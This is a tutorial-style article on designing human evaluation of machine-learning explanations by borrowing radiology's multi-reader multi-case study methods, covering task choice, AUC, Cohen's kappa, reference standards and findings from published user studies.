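# Reader Studies for Model Explanations: Designing Human Evaluation on the Model of Radiology

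## What a reader study is, and how it maps onto model explanations

A reader study is an experiment in which several people interpret images or other material, and the experimenters score their answers against a separately established truth. The term comes from radiology, where doctors "read" scans. Radiologists use reader studies to compare two ways of making an image or to test whether a computer aid improves their work. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thinks about these studies. It defines them as studies in which readers perform a specified clinical task and give an objective interpretation, such as a rating of how likely it is that a disease is present. A questionnaire on whether clinicians "like" a tool is not a reader study, because liking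 a tool may have little to do with whether it helps them read better.

The distinction carries over to machine learning. Many models now come with explanations, a term that covers anything shown to a person to account for a model's output or its inner workings. Developers hope that explanations will help people catch a model's mistakes and rely on it where it is right. Testing this requires comparing how particular people judge particular outputs with and without the explanation. Radiologists have worked on similar questions for decades. Some parts of their method are easy to apply to explanations, but others are difficult.

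### How a radiology reader study runs

Carolyn Van Dyke's study compared two forms of magnetic resonance imaging for detecting aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use its data to show how to plan later studies. The 114 patients, 45 with a dissection and 69 without, each had both single spin-echo images and a cinematic sequence. Five radiologists, working independently, rated every patient's images in each form from 1 (definitely no dissection) to 5 (definitely a dissection), giving 5 × 114 × 2 = 1,140 ratings. Statisticians call this design fully crossed because every reader judges every case in every condition. A condition is one of the things being compared, which radiologists usually call a modality.

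The investigators need a reference standard, which is a way to establish which patients have the disease without relying on the readings. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* used tissue results where a lesion had led to biopsy or surgery, and otherwise at least 24 months of follow-up imaging. Many diseases are rare in the clinic, so investigators often enrich the set by including more diseased or difficult cases than a doctor would normally see. An enriched study can isolate the difference between two reading conditions, but it does not measure how accurately doctors perform in daily practice. Petrick and colleagues consider this limitation often, though not always, acceptable.

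For devices that mark suspicious regions on an image, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends how to carry out most of the remaining steps. Readers practise the task and the rating scale on cases outside the test set, then read the test cases in random order. If the same person reads a case in two sessions, the sessions should be at least four weeks apart, because remembering the first reading may influence the second. For each case, the reader can first make the clinical decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and then give a finer rating that agrees with it. The investigators compute a score for each reader under each condition, average the scores across readers within each condition, and subtract one average from the other.

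A study with one reader, or with five readers and ten cases, could show such a difference but would not settle the comparison. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, imagines two radiologists of equal skill, one of whom recommends a biopsy at the slightest sign of abnormality. That radiologist finds more cancers but also recommends more biopsies that turn out negative. Readers also differ in skill, cases differ in difficulty, and a reader may find a case easy only because they have seen a similar one. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, describes a trial of 42,760 women, with one reader per image, in which digital mammography beat film by a wide margin among women with dense breasts. A later study used images from 716 of those women, with 20 readers in each of its parts, and found no difference. The two studies also had different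 mixes of cases, and Metz warns that failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists, but anyone who relied on the first result alone would have been too confident.

A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study samples both readers and cases. In *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014) reviewed 51 MRMC studies and found that the median number of readers was 6 and that 47 studies were fully crossed. They argue for using several readers because, once one radiologist has read 20 cases, having a second read the same 20 adds more information than having the first read 20 more.

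### Kinds of explanation

The most widely used explanation in radiology is the heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image regions that mattered most to the model's prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, describes how one common method, Grad-CAM, produces it. The software traces gradients back from the predicted class to the network's final convolutional layer and uses them to estimate which parts of the image contributed most. The radiologist might then see a warm-coloured patch over a nodule on a chest scan.

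A similar example is an earlier mammogram that the program shows beside the new one. It contains a mass that looks the same and proved malignant, and the doctor judges whether the resemblance is a good reason for the model's answer. A written rationale gives the reason in words. For example, a model that handles both images and language may answer "malignant" and add that the mass has spiky margins, as cancers often do.

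A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, and a feature description is a short label for whatever activates it, such as "chest drains in X-rays". The description need not refer to any single output. Researchers obtain large numbers of features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to describe the internal activity with few active units at a time. An older technique, testing with concept activation vectors, starts from the label. For example, researchers collect images of nodules with spiky margins and others with smooth margins, find the direction that separates the two sets, and count how often that direction raises the model's score for a given diagnosis.

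Any of these explanations can look right and still misdescribe the model. The *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* review distinguishes plausibility, how well an explanation fits what a clinician expects, from faithfulness, how well it reflects the model's computation. A heatmap centred on the tumour is plausible even if the model relied on something else, and nobody can tell by looking whether it is faithful.

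### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve

Metz shows that the percentage of correct answers is a misleading score for a reader, because if 1% of patients have a disease, calling everyone healthy is 99% accurate. The same problem arises in a study of explanations. If a model is right 99 times in 100, a reader who accepts every output scores 99% without catching any of the model's mistakes.

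Radiologists therefore report both sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the reader calls positive, and specificity, the share of healthy cases the reader calls negative. In a study where people look for a model's mistakes, a wrong output takes the place of a diseased case. Sensitivity becomes the share of wrong outputs the reader flags, and specificity becomes the share of correct outputs the reader accepts.

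Suppose a model has labelled six X-rays, three incorrectly and three correctly. A reader rates each label from 1 (definitely right) to 5 (definitely wrong). The wrong labels receive 5, 4 and 2, and the right ones 3, 2 and 1. The number of mistakes the reader catches depends on the lowest rating that counts as flagging a label.

| Reader flags labels rated | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
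| 5 only | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| 4 or more | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 or more | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 or more | 3/3 | 0/3 |

Each row applies a different cutoff to the same ratings, reflecting how cautious the reader is. Plotting sensitivity against 1 minus specificity for all the rows gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises how well the reader separates wrong from right labels across all cutoffs. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and 1 to perfect separation.

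Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain the area under the ROC curve as the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. In a study of model explanations, where wrong labels take the place of diseased cases, this is easy to calculate by hand. Each wrong label is paired with each right one, and the pair scores 1 if the wrong label has the higher suspicion rating, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The area is the average of these scores.

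| | Right label rated 3 | Right label rated 2 | Right label rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label rated 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong label rated 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong label rated 2 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The nine scores add up to 7.5, so the AUC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83. Joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives the same figure.

Suppose the reader sees the six labels again with heatmaps and changes one rating, giving the third wrong label a 4 instead of a 2. All nine pairs now score 1, so the AUC rises to 1.00. This apparently large benefit from the heatmaps would come from one reader changing the rating for one X-ray.

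Metz notes that when two ROC curves cross, they can have the same AUC even though one condition is clearly better in the range that matters in practice, for example where readers must keep false alarms rare.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC all presuppose that somebody knows the truth. Where nobody does, or where investigators want to check the experts who will supply it, they often measure how far readers agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters the readers. According to McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that people who do not know the answer and merely guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

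κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader gives each answer. Suppose two readers judge 100 model outputs. Both flag 20, both accept 60, and each flags 10 that the other accepts. They agree on 80 of 100, so pₒ = 0.80. Each flags 30% and accepts 70%, so pₑ = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

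Kappa measures whether readers agree, not whether they are right. If a persuasive heatmap misleads two readers in the same way on every case, their kappa can be 1 even though both are wrong.

### Random and fixed factors

Before computing how uncertain a result is, investigators must decide which readers and cases the conclusion should cover. Metz suggests imagining that another laboratory repeats the study and asking whether it would recruit new readers, collect new cases, or do both. A factor is random if its levels, such as the individual readers or cases, represent a larger population to which the conclusion should extend, so that a repetition would draw new ones, and fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels in the study.

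Hillis and Schartz explain that treating cases as random extends a study's conclusion to new patients, and treating readers as random extends it to new radiologists. If either is treated as fixed, the conclusion applies only to the cases or readers in the study. Most investigators want to generalize to both, and for this Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more. The conditions being compared are normally fixed, so a comparison of Grad-CAM with no heatmap supports a conclusion about Grad-CAM but not about other heatmaps.

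Studies of explanations add a factor, the model that produced the outputs. If one model produced all the outputs, that factor is fixed, and even a study with hundreds of readers and cases gives no statistical basis for expecting the same benefit with a different model.

### Carrying the parts across

The table uses a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays.

| Radiology | Explanation study | Example |
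|---|---|---|
| Reader | Person who judges the cases | Radiologist, crowdworker or machine-learning researcher |
| Case | An input with the model's output and explanation | X-ray, label "pneumothorax" and heatmap |
| Modality | Condition | Label alone, or label with heatmap |
| Truth | Reference standard for the output or for the model's behaviour | Confirmed diagnosis, or a flaw that the investigators built into the model |
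| Lesion | A specific fault to find | Wrong label, false step in a rationale, or reliance on an irrelevant object |
| Missed lesion | Overreliance: following the model when it is wrong | Reader accepts a wrong label |
| False alarm | Underreliance: rejecting the model when it is right | Reader rejects a correct label |

In a comparison with and without explanations, the same X-ray and label appear in both conditions, and the heatmap appears in only one. For feature descriptions, the case is the feature together with its label.

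A reader study of model explanations shares the limits of a reader study in radiology. Metz places diagnostic accuracy, which reader studies measure, on the second of six levels of evidence, above the physical quality of the image and below the effects on doctors' thinking, on treatment, on patients' health and on society. Automated checks of faithfulness, which need no readers, resemble the first level. A heatmap that passes these checks may not help anyone, and even one that helps readers in a laboratory may not benefit patients.

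The mapping is harder to apply because people use explanations for different purposes. A doctor wants to know whether to accept a particular output, while an auditor wants to know whether the model works for the right reasons. The *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* review mentions pneumothorax models that rely on the chest drains doctors use to treat the condition. Suppose such a model labels an X-ray correctly and a faithful heatmap highlights the drain. If the study asks whether the label is correct, a reader who calls it wrong has made an error, which lowers specificity. In an audit for shortcuts, the same suspicion of the model would count as a correct detection. Investigators therefore have to choose the purpose before scoring, and a high AUC for one purpose is weak evidence that the explanations serve another.

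Establishing ground truth is harder. The label can often be checked against a confirmed diagnosis, and the reference standard is then no worse than in radiology. But there is generally no equivalent of a biopsy for checking whether the model relied on the drain. Experts can judge whether a heatmap is plausible, but their agreement does not show that it is faithful to the model. Investigators can instead plant a known flaw in a model, or alter its inputs and observe what changes, but they need to justify each of these substitutes separately.

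Radiologists also know the disease before a study begins, whereas readers of explanations may first encounter the model at case one and have a fair idea of its failings by case fifty. Petrick and colleagues want readers trained beforehand so that they do not learn the tool during the study, and Gallas (2006), in *Reader Studies*, advises testing readers during the study without letting them learn. That advice is hard to follow here because one purpose of explanations is to teach people how a model behaves, and readers carry what they learn under one condition into the next.

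## What readers are asked to do and how their answers are scored

Before recruiting anyone, investigators have to decide what readers will do with an explanation. They usually choose among four tasks: rating the explanation, predicting the model's output, looking for signs that the model is wrong or biased, or making their own decision with the model's help. The choice matters because the same explanation can do well on one task and badly on another. The table illustrates each task with a question about the pneumothorax model described earlier.

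| Task | Question to the reader | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How well does this heatmap show why the model chose this label? | Average rating |
| Predicting | What label will the model give this X-ray? | Share of the model's outputs predicted correctly |
| Detecting | Is this label wrong? Does the model rely on something irrelevant? | Mistakes found and false alarms, or AUC |
| Deciding | Does this patient have a pneumothorax? | Accuracy, or sensitivity and specificity |

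### Rating an explanation

In a rating task, the reader sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, and gives an opinion on a scale. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked participants to answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Other questionnaires ask about trust, satisfaction or mental effort. Investigators then compare the average answers under each condition. Ratings are easy to collect and need no reference standard, because opinions of an explanation are not scored as correct or incorrect.

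For the same reason, a high rating is weak evidence that anyone has understood the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, 27 ophthalmologists judged their own understanding of six kinds of model output and often overestimated it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, describes an experiment in which people lowered their opinion of their own understanding once they had to apply it.

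Explanations can also raise trust in an untrustworthy model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they revealed the bias. An investigator using trust ratings to choose between the explanations would have picked the misleading ones.

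### Predicting the model's output

A person who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers call this property of a model simulatability and test it in two ways. In forward simulation, the reader sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. An answer counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

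A reader who knows the subject can score well on such a test without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal used a classifier of film reviews that was right about 81% of the time, so a participant who ignored the classifier and just judged whether each review was favourable could have predicted about 81% of its outputs. They prevented this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. They also tested participants on inputs whose explanations they had not seen, because some explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, approximates the model around one input with a weighted sum of features, and its display includes the predicted output.

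Thirty-two undergraduates, some of whom took part twice, completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. They predicted the outputs of the review classifier or of a second model that estimated from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME
- Anchor, which gives a rule under which the output almost always stays the same
- a prototype, meaning a similar known case
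- a path of small edits to the input that ends in a different output
- a combination of the other four

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how a change to the input would affect the output, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

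LIME improved participants' predictions about the income model by 11.3 percentage points (95% margin of error 8.8), and prototypes improved their counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points (margin 8.6). No other method produced a clear improvement, though the margins are wide enough that some of the others may help too. Even the two positive results call for caution, because Hase and Bansal analysed the five methods by kind of data and again by kind of test. That makes 20 comparisons, of which about one would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no method helped. They attribute any gain to the explanations, but participants always made their predictions without explanations first, so practice may account for some of it.

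The same participants' ratings were a poor guide to these results. On the income model, the combined explanation received an average rating of 5.1 out of 7, one of the highest in the study, but improved prediction accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. For the film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that when participants rated an explanation 5 instead of 4, they predicted correctly between 2.9 percentage points less often and 5.2 percentage points more often. There could be a weak relationship, but an investigator could not use the ratings in place of the test.

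Later researchers have changed both the test and the models. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned when they had to predict, so *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternated learning with testing. More recent studies test language models that explain themselves. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that such explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise altered news stories, but saw much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) keeps Hase and Bansal's before-and-after comparison and adds language models as judges alongside human users.

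In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models of very different strength took the place of human readers. Explanations from a model with no special training in explaining itself did not improve their predictions. Once the model had been trained to explain itself, its explanations helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones, apparently because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. If people behave similarly, a simulatability score from one group of readers may not hold for readers with more or less skill.

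Asking readers to predict the model's output also doesn't test whether they can tell if the model is right. An auditor may find it useful to know that the pneumothorax model reacts to any chest drain, but a reader can predict that model's output perfectly without realising that it is wrong.

### Detecting mistakes and bias

In a detection task, the reader looks at outputs and their explanations and judges whether something is wrong. Investigators may record which outputs the reader flags, how many bugs the reader finds, or whether the reader can name a bias. Rong and colleagues found mixed results. Participants detected about half of the problems in one study and most of them in another, while in a third, people who could see how the model worked were less able to spot its wrong predictions. Rong and colleagues list 15 papers on detecting undesired behaviour, but several of these instead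 asked participants to rate how fair a model seemed.

If readers only answer "accept" or "reject", researchers can confuse two effects, even when they measure both sensitivity and specificity. An explanation may help readers tell wrong outputs from right ones, or it may just make them more likely to accept or reject any output.

A finer rating can separate explanations that merely reassure readers from those that give them useful information. Suppose a reader rates eight outputs, four right and four wrong, from 0 (certainly right) to 100 (certainly wrong) and flags those rated 50 or more. The reader rates them first without explanations, then with reassuring explanations that lower every rating by 20 points, and finally with informative ones.

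| Explanations | Ratings of wrong outputs | Ratings of right outputs | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85, 70, 60, 35 | 65, 45, 30, 20 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.81 |
| Reassuring | 65, 50, 40, 15 | 45, 25, 10, 0 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 0.81 |
| Informative | 90, 80, 70, 40 | 45, 30, 20, 10 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0.94 |

With the reassuring explanations, the reader misses one more mistake and raises one fewer false alarm. The AUC stays at 0.81 because it depends only on the order of the ratings, which has not changed. Accuracy, however, can rise even when the reader gets no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If the model were right 90% of the time and the reader kept the same sensitivity and specificity with each set of explanations, the reassuring ones would raise the reader's accuracy from 75% to 95%.

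An explanation study can use the AUC of readers' ratings as its primary endpoint, the result by which the investigators agreed in advance to judge the explanations. They compute the AUC for each reader separately and then average, because one reader may give a 60 where another would give a 30. A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions than a scale from 1 to 5 and should produce fewer ties. The question has to be about the model's output, such as "How likely is it that this label is wrong?", because a reader may be sure of a label but dislike its heatmap.

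A shift towards acceptance can do harm even if the AUC does not reflect it, because the reader with the reassuring explanations misses an extra mistake, which in a hospital could be a collapsed lung. The reader should therefore accept or reject the output before rating it, much as FDA recommends collecting the clinical decision before the finer score. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the decision and show the reader's threshold for accepting an output, while the AUC is calculated from the rating.

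In a study of bias, each case is a whole model rather than one X-ray, because relying on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, for example, is a property of the model. To measure how well readers discriminate, investigators would have to show them several models, some with the bias and some without. If they show only one biased model, they can count how many readers find the bias, but not how many would also have suspected a sound model.

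Readers searching for mistakes probably look harder than they would in ordinary work. They may also notice that an output is wrong without knowing the right answer.

### Making a decision with the model's help

In a decision task, the reader sees the case, the model's advice and perhaps an explanation, and answers the underlying question. The investigators score the answer against the truth. They can also measure overreliance and underreliance, which Rong and colleagues call overtrust and undertrust, by recording how often the reader agrees with the model, separately for correct and incorrect advice.

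Buçinca and colleagues tested whether asking people to predict an AI's answers leads to the same conclusions as asking them to make the decisions themselves. Online participants saw 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in each meal, and was wrong on 6 of the 24. Half of the pictures came with an inductive explanation (four meals that the AI treated as similar) and half with a deductive one (a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised). In one experiment, the analysis included 183 people, who knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, it included 102 people, who judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with both advice and explanations.

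When predicting, 62% of participants preferred the AI with inductive explanations, but when deciding, 63% preferred the one with deductive explanations. Yet deductive explanations led to worse decisions when the AI was wrong. Participants then answered correctly 63% of the time with inductive explanations and 48% with deductive ones. When the AI was right, they answered correctly 78% and 81% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Testing only prediction would have missed the disadvantage of deductive explanations, because accuracy on that task was 64% with both kinds.

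The question about fat had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly when the AI was wrong had rejected its advice. The inductive explanations raised sensitivity to the AI's errors by 15 points and lowered specificity by 3 points. If they had only made readers more suspicious of the AI in general, specificity would probably have fallen further, though only a finer rating scale could have settled this.

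Overall accuracy is harder to interpret. It was 46% without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. A participant who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 75%, so the rise from 68% to 74% could come partly from people following the AI more often.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks differ in how much attention people give the explanations. People have to study the explanations to predict what the AI will decide, but they can skip them when making their own decision about a meal. When 11 further participants made the decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the inductive explanations, as people in the prediction experiment had, though this group was very small. The main results held when the researchers repeated both online experiments. However, the experiments used only one simulated AI and some pictures of food, so they can show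 that a prediction task may mislead, but not how often it does.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians a decision task. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They saw two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the investigators had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

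The bias was fairly plain in these explanations. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), its explanation highlighted body fat. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that other explanations pointed to low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

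| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

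The investigators scored the share of diagnostic judgements that were correct, but this score does not show the reason for the failure. The clinicians may not have noticed that the model was relying on body fat, or they may have noticed but not known how much to discount its prediction. Asking them to rate how likely the model was to be wrong with each diagnosis would have helped distinguish these two possibilities.

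*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles on decision tasks and found a similar pattern. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly over the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

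Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations that show similar or contrasting cases, but their findings on heatmaps agree with Haag's average. In one study that they rate as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and when heatmaps led the surgeons to change their answers, 31% of the changes were for the worse. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce overreliance. They left it out of their main analysis because it used hand-designed explanations.

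A decision task does not reveal what readers have understood, since they can reach a good decision by ignoring the explanation.

### What existing studies measure

Most papers on explainable AI include no tests with people, though estimates of the share that do vary with the papers surveyed. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers the whole literature. It cites an earlier survey of 300 papers at leading conferences, which found that one in five involved actual users.

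Existing studies often lack the parts a radiologist would look for first. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies and found that most of the studies could not be reproduced, did not discuss their limitations, and did not compare the explanation with a baseline or with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. Most also did not closely reflect real users and applications. Rong and colleagues point out that, without a baseline, a comparison of several explanations will always have a winner, even if none of them helps.

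Rong and colleagues sorted their 97 papers by what the investigators measured. Explanations usually increased participants' sense that they understood, but had mixed effects when participants had to demonstrate their understanding. About half of the papers that compared trust with and without explanations found an increase. That increase may include trust in wrong outputs, so it is not necessarily an improvement.

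The 51 clinical studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review had a median of 10 clinicians. Of these studies, 21 collected opinions or expert checks without measuring whether explanations changed anyone's diagnosis. Among the studies that explicitly measured an outcome, the review counts how many reported a positive effect.

| Outcome | Typical measure | Studies with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
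| Actionability | Ratings of clinical usefulness | 20 of 22 |
| Understandability | Ratings of clarity, some comprehension tests | 25 of 33 |
| Trust | Self-reported trust | 24 of 33 |
| Diagnostic decisions | Accuracy with and without help | 23 of 34 |
| Safety | Resistance to wrong advice | 2 of 6 |

Explanations thus look best when clinicians rate their usefulness and worst when investigators test what happens when the model is wrong. Only six studies tested safety, and this count weights a study of 6 clinicians the same as one of 60. But the contrast also appears within individual studies. Four of the six also measured actionability. Three of those four reported a positive effect on actionability and the fourth a mixed one, but only one of the four reported a positive effect on safety. In one study with a favourable result for actionability, the 10 clinicians went along with the AI in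 86% of the cases it had misclassified.

Both studies with positive safety results used explanations designed to slow readers down or make them weigh alternatives. One showed readers the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases.

The figure for diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable to explanations. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeons among the positive results, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the AI's predictions.

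### Ratings as a secondary endpoint

It is still useful to ask readers what they think. Buçinca and colleagues, whose experiments are among the strongest evidence against relying on ratings, recommend using ratings to complement measures of performance. Clinicians who find an explanation tiresome may stop looking at it, and then it cannot help them, however well it works in a laboratory. Ratings may also help researchers interpret a disappointing result, such as heatmaps leaving the AUC unchanged, by showing whether readers found the heatmaps confusing or found them clear and were still misled.

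Rong and colleagues advise collecting both self-reported and observed measures, because people may say they trust a model and then not follow it. An explanation that raises trust without changing how well people detect errors deserves particular suspicion, and researchers would miss it if they didn't collect ratings. Early in development, when the aim is to learn what clinicians need, opinions alone may be enough. Ud Din and colleagues suggest perception surveys at that stage, reader studies that measure diagnostic accuracy before deployment, and trials in real clinics when regulatory approval is at stake.

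Investigators should name ratings as secondary endpoints before they collect any data, so that they cannot later substitute favourable ratings for a poor AUC. Several questions about trust are better than one, since a single question cannot cover everything the word means. It is safer to ask for opinions after a block of cases than after every X-ray. Thinking aloud may have made Buçinca and colleagues' participants study the explanations more closely, and if so, asking about the heatmap after every X-ray could have the same effect.

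## Reference standards: deciding what the right answer is

Apart from ratings, every score described so far compares a reader's answers with the correct ones. Radiologists establish the correct answers in several ways, each of which is sometimes wrong. Explanation studies have the same problems, and another because establishing facts about a model requires different evidence from establishing facts about a patient.

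### Biopsy, follow-up and expert panels

The most direct evidence of a disease such as cancer comes from a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue from the suspicious area and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The needle may still miss the tumour. Biopsies also carry risks, so doctors rarely perform them on people whose scans look normal. Investigators follow these patients instead, and count the original scan as negative if no cancer appears within a set period, often one or two years. A slow-growing cancer may stay hidden longer, and a cancer found during the period may not have existed at the time of the scan.

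Many findings on a chest X-ray never lead to a biopsy, and waiting does not settle them either, because a mild pneumonia, for example, may clear up within weeks. For such findings, investigators ask a panel of experts to judge each case. The panel can use information that the study's readers lack, such as laboratory results or a later CT scan, and can settle disagreements by vote or discussion. If the panel members see only the X-ray, they may make the same mistakes as the readers.

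### How a faulty standard distorts the results

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reader and the reference standard are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of cases, so the study would report 82% accuracy for a reader who is right 90% of the time, and 90% for a reader who is always right.

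Differences between conditions shrink too. If explanations raise a reader's true accuracy from 80% to 90%, accuracy measured against the same standard rises from 74% to 82%, or 8 points instead of 10.

The distortion is worse when readers are looking for something rare. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 outputs, and the reader and the reference standard each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The standard marks 180 outputs as wrong, but only 90 of them are. The reader flags 81 of those 90 and 9 of the other 90, so the reader's measured sensitivity is 90/180, or 50%.

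All these figures assume independent errors. If a panel and a reader misjudge the same ambiguous shadows, they agree more than 82% of the time, and the reader appears more accurate than calculated.

Another fault, verification bias, arises when investigators learn the truth for only some cases and the test result influences which ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A reader flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%. Doctors biopsy everyone the reader flagged but follow up only a tenth of the rest. The verified cases then include 80 flagged and 2 unflagged patients with cancer, and 90 flagged and 81 unflagged healthy patients. Based on these cases, sensitivity appears to be 98% and specificity 47%. An explanation study would have the same problem if investigators checked the model's outputs only when a reader objected to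 them, because they would not learn of most of the mistakes that readers missed.

Incorporation bias occurs when the method under test helps determine the reference standard. An MRI scan will look accurate if doctors used it to make the final diagnosis. In an explanation study, a panel might read the model's rationale before deciding whether its label is correct. A persuasive rationale could then mislead both the panel and the readers, and the study would record overreliance as correct acceptance. To prevent this, the panel should judge the X-ray before seeing anything the model produced.

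### Three kinds of truth

A study of explanations may need to establish up to three things, each with its own evidence.

| Question | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input's label right? | The dataset lists an X-ray as showing a pneumothorax. Does it? | Other tests, follow-up or an expert panel |
| Is the model's output right? | The model answers "no pneumothorax". Is that true? | Comparison with a verified label, or a panel's judgement of the output |
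| Is the explanation faithful to the model? | The heatmap highlights the edge of the lung. Did that region drive the answer? | Changing the input and rerunning the model, or building a model whose reasons are known |

Mistakes in the labels lead to mistakes in scoring the model's outputs. If a dataset wrongly lists a patient as healthy and the model correctly reports a pneumothorax, the study counts the output as an error and anyone who accepts it as overreliant. Verifying the label fixes this, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A model can be right because it relied on a chest drain while its heatmap highlights the lung.

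*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of faithfulness measures. Perturbation measures remove or alter the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and record how much the model's prediction changes. The results depend on how the researcher alters the input, and different versions of the test can give conflicting results. Localisation measures compute how much the explanation overlaps a region known to matter. They usually need artificial data in which only that region distinguishes the classes, and even then an accurate model may rely on some other feature.

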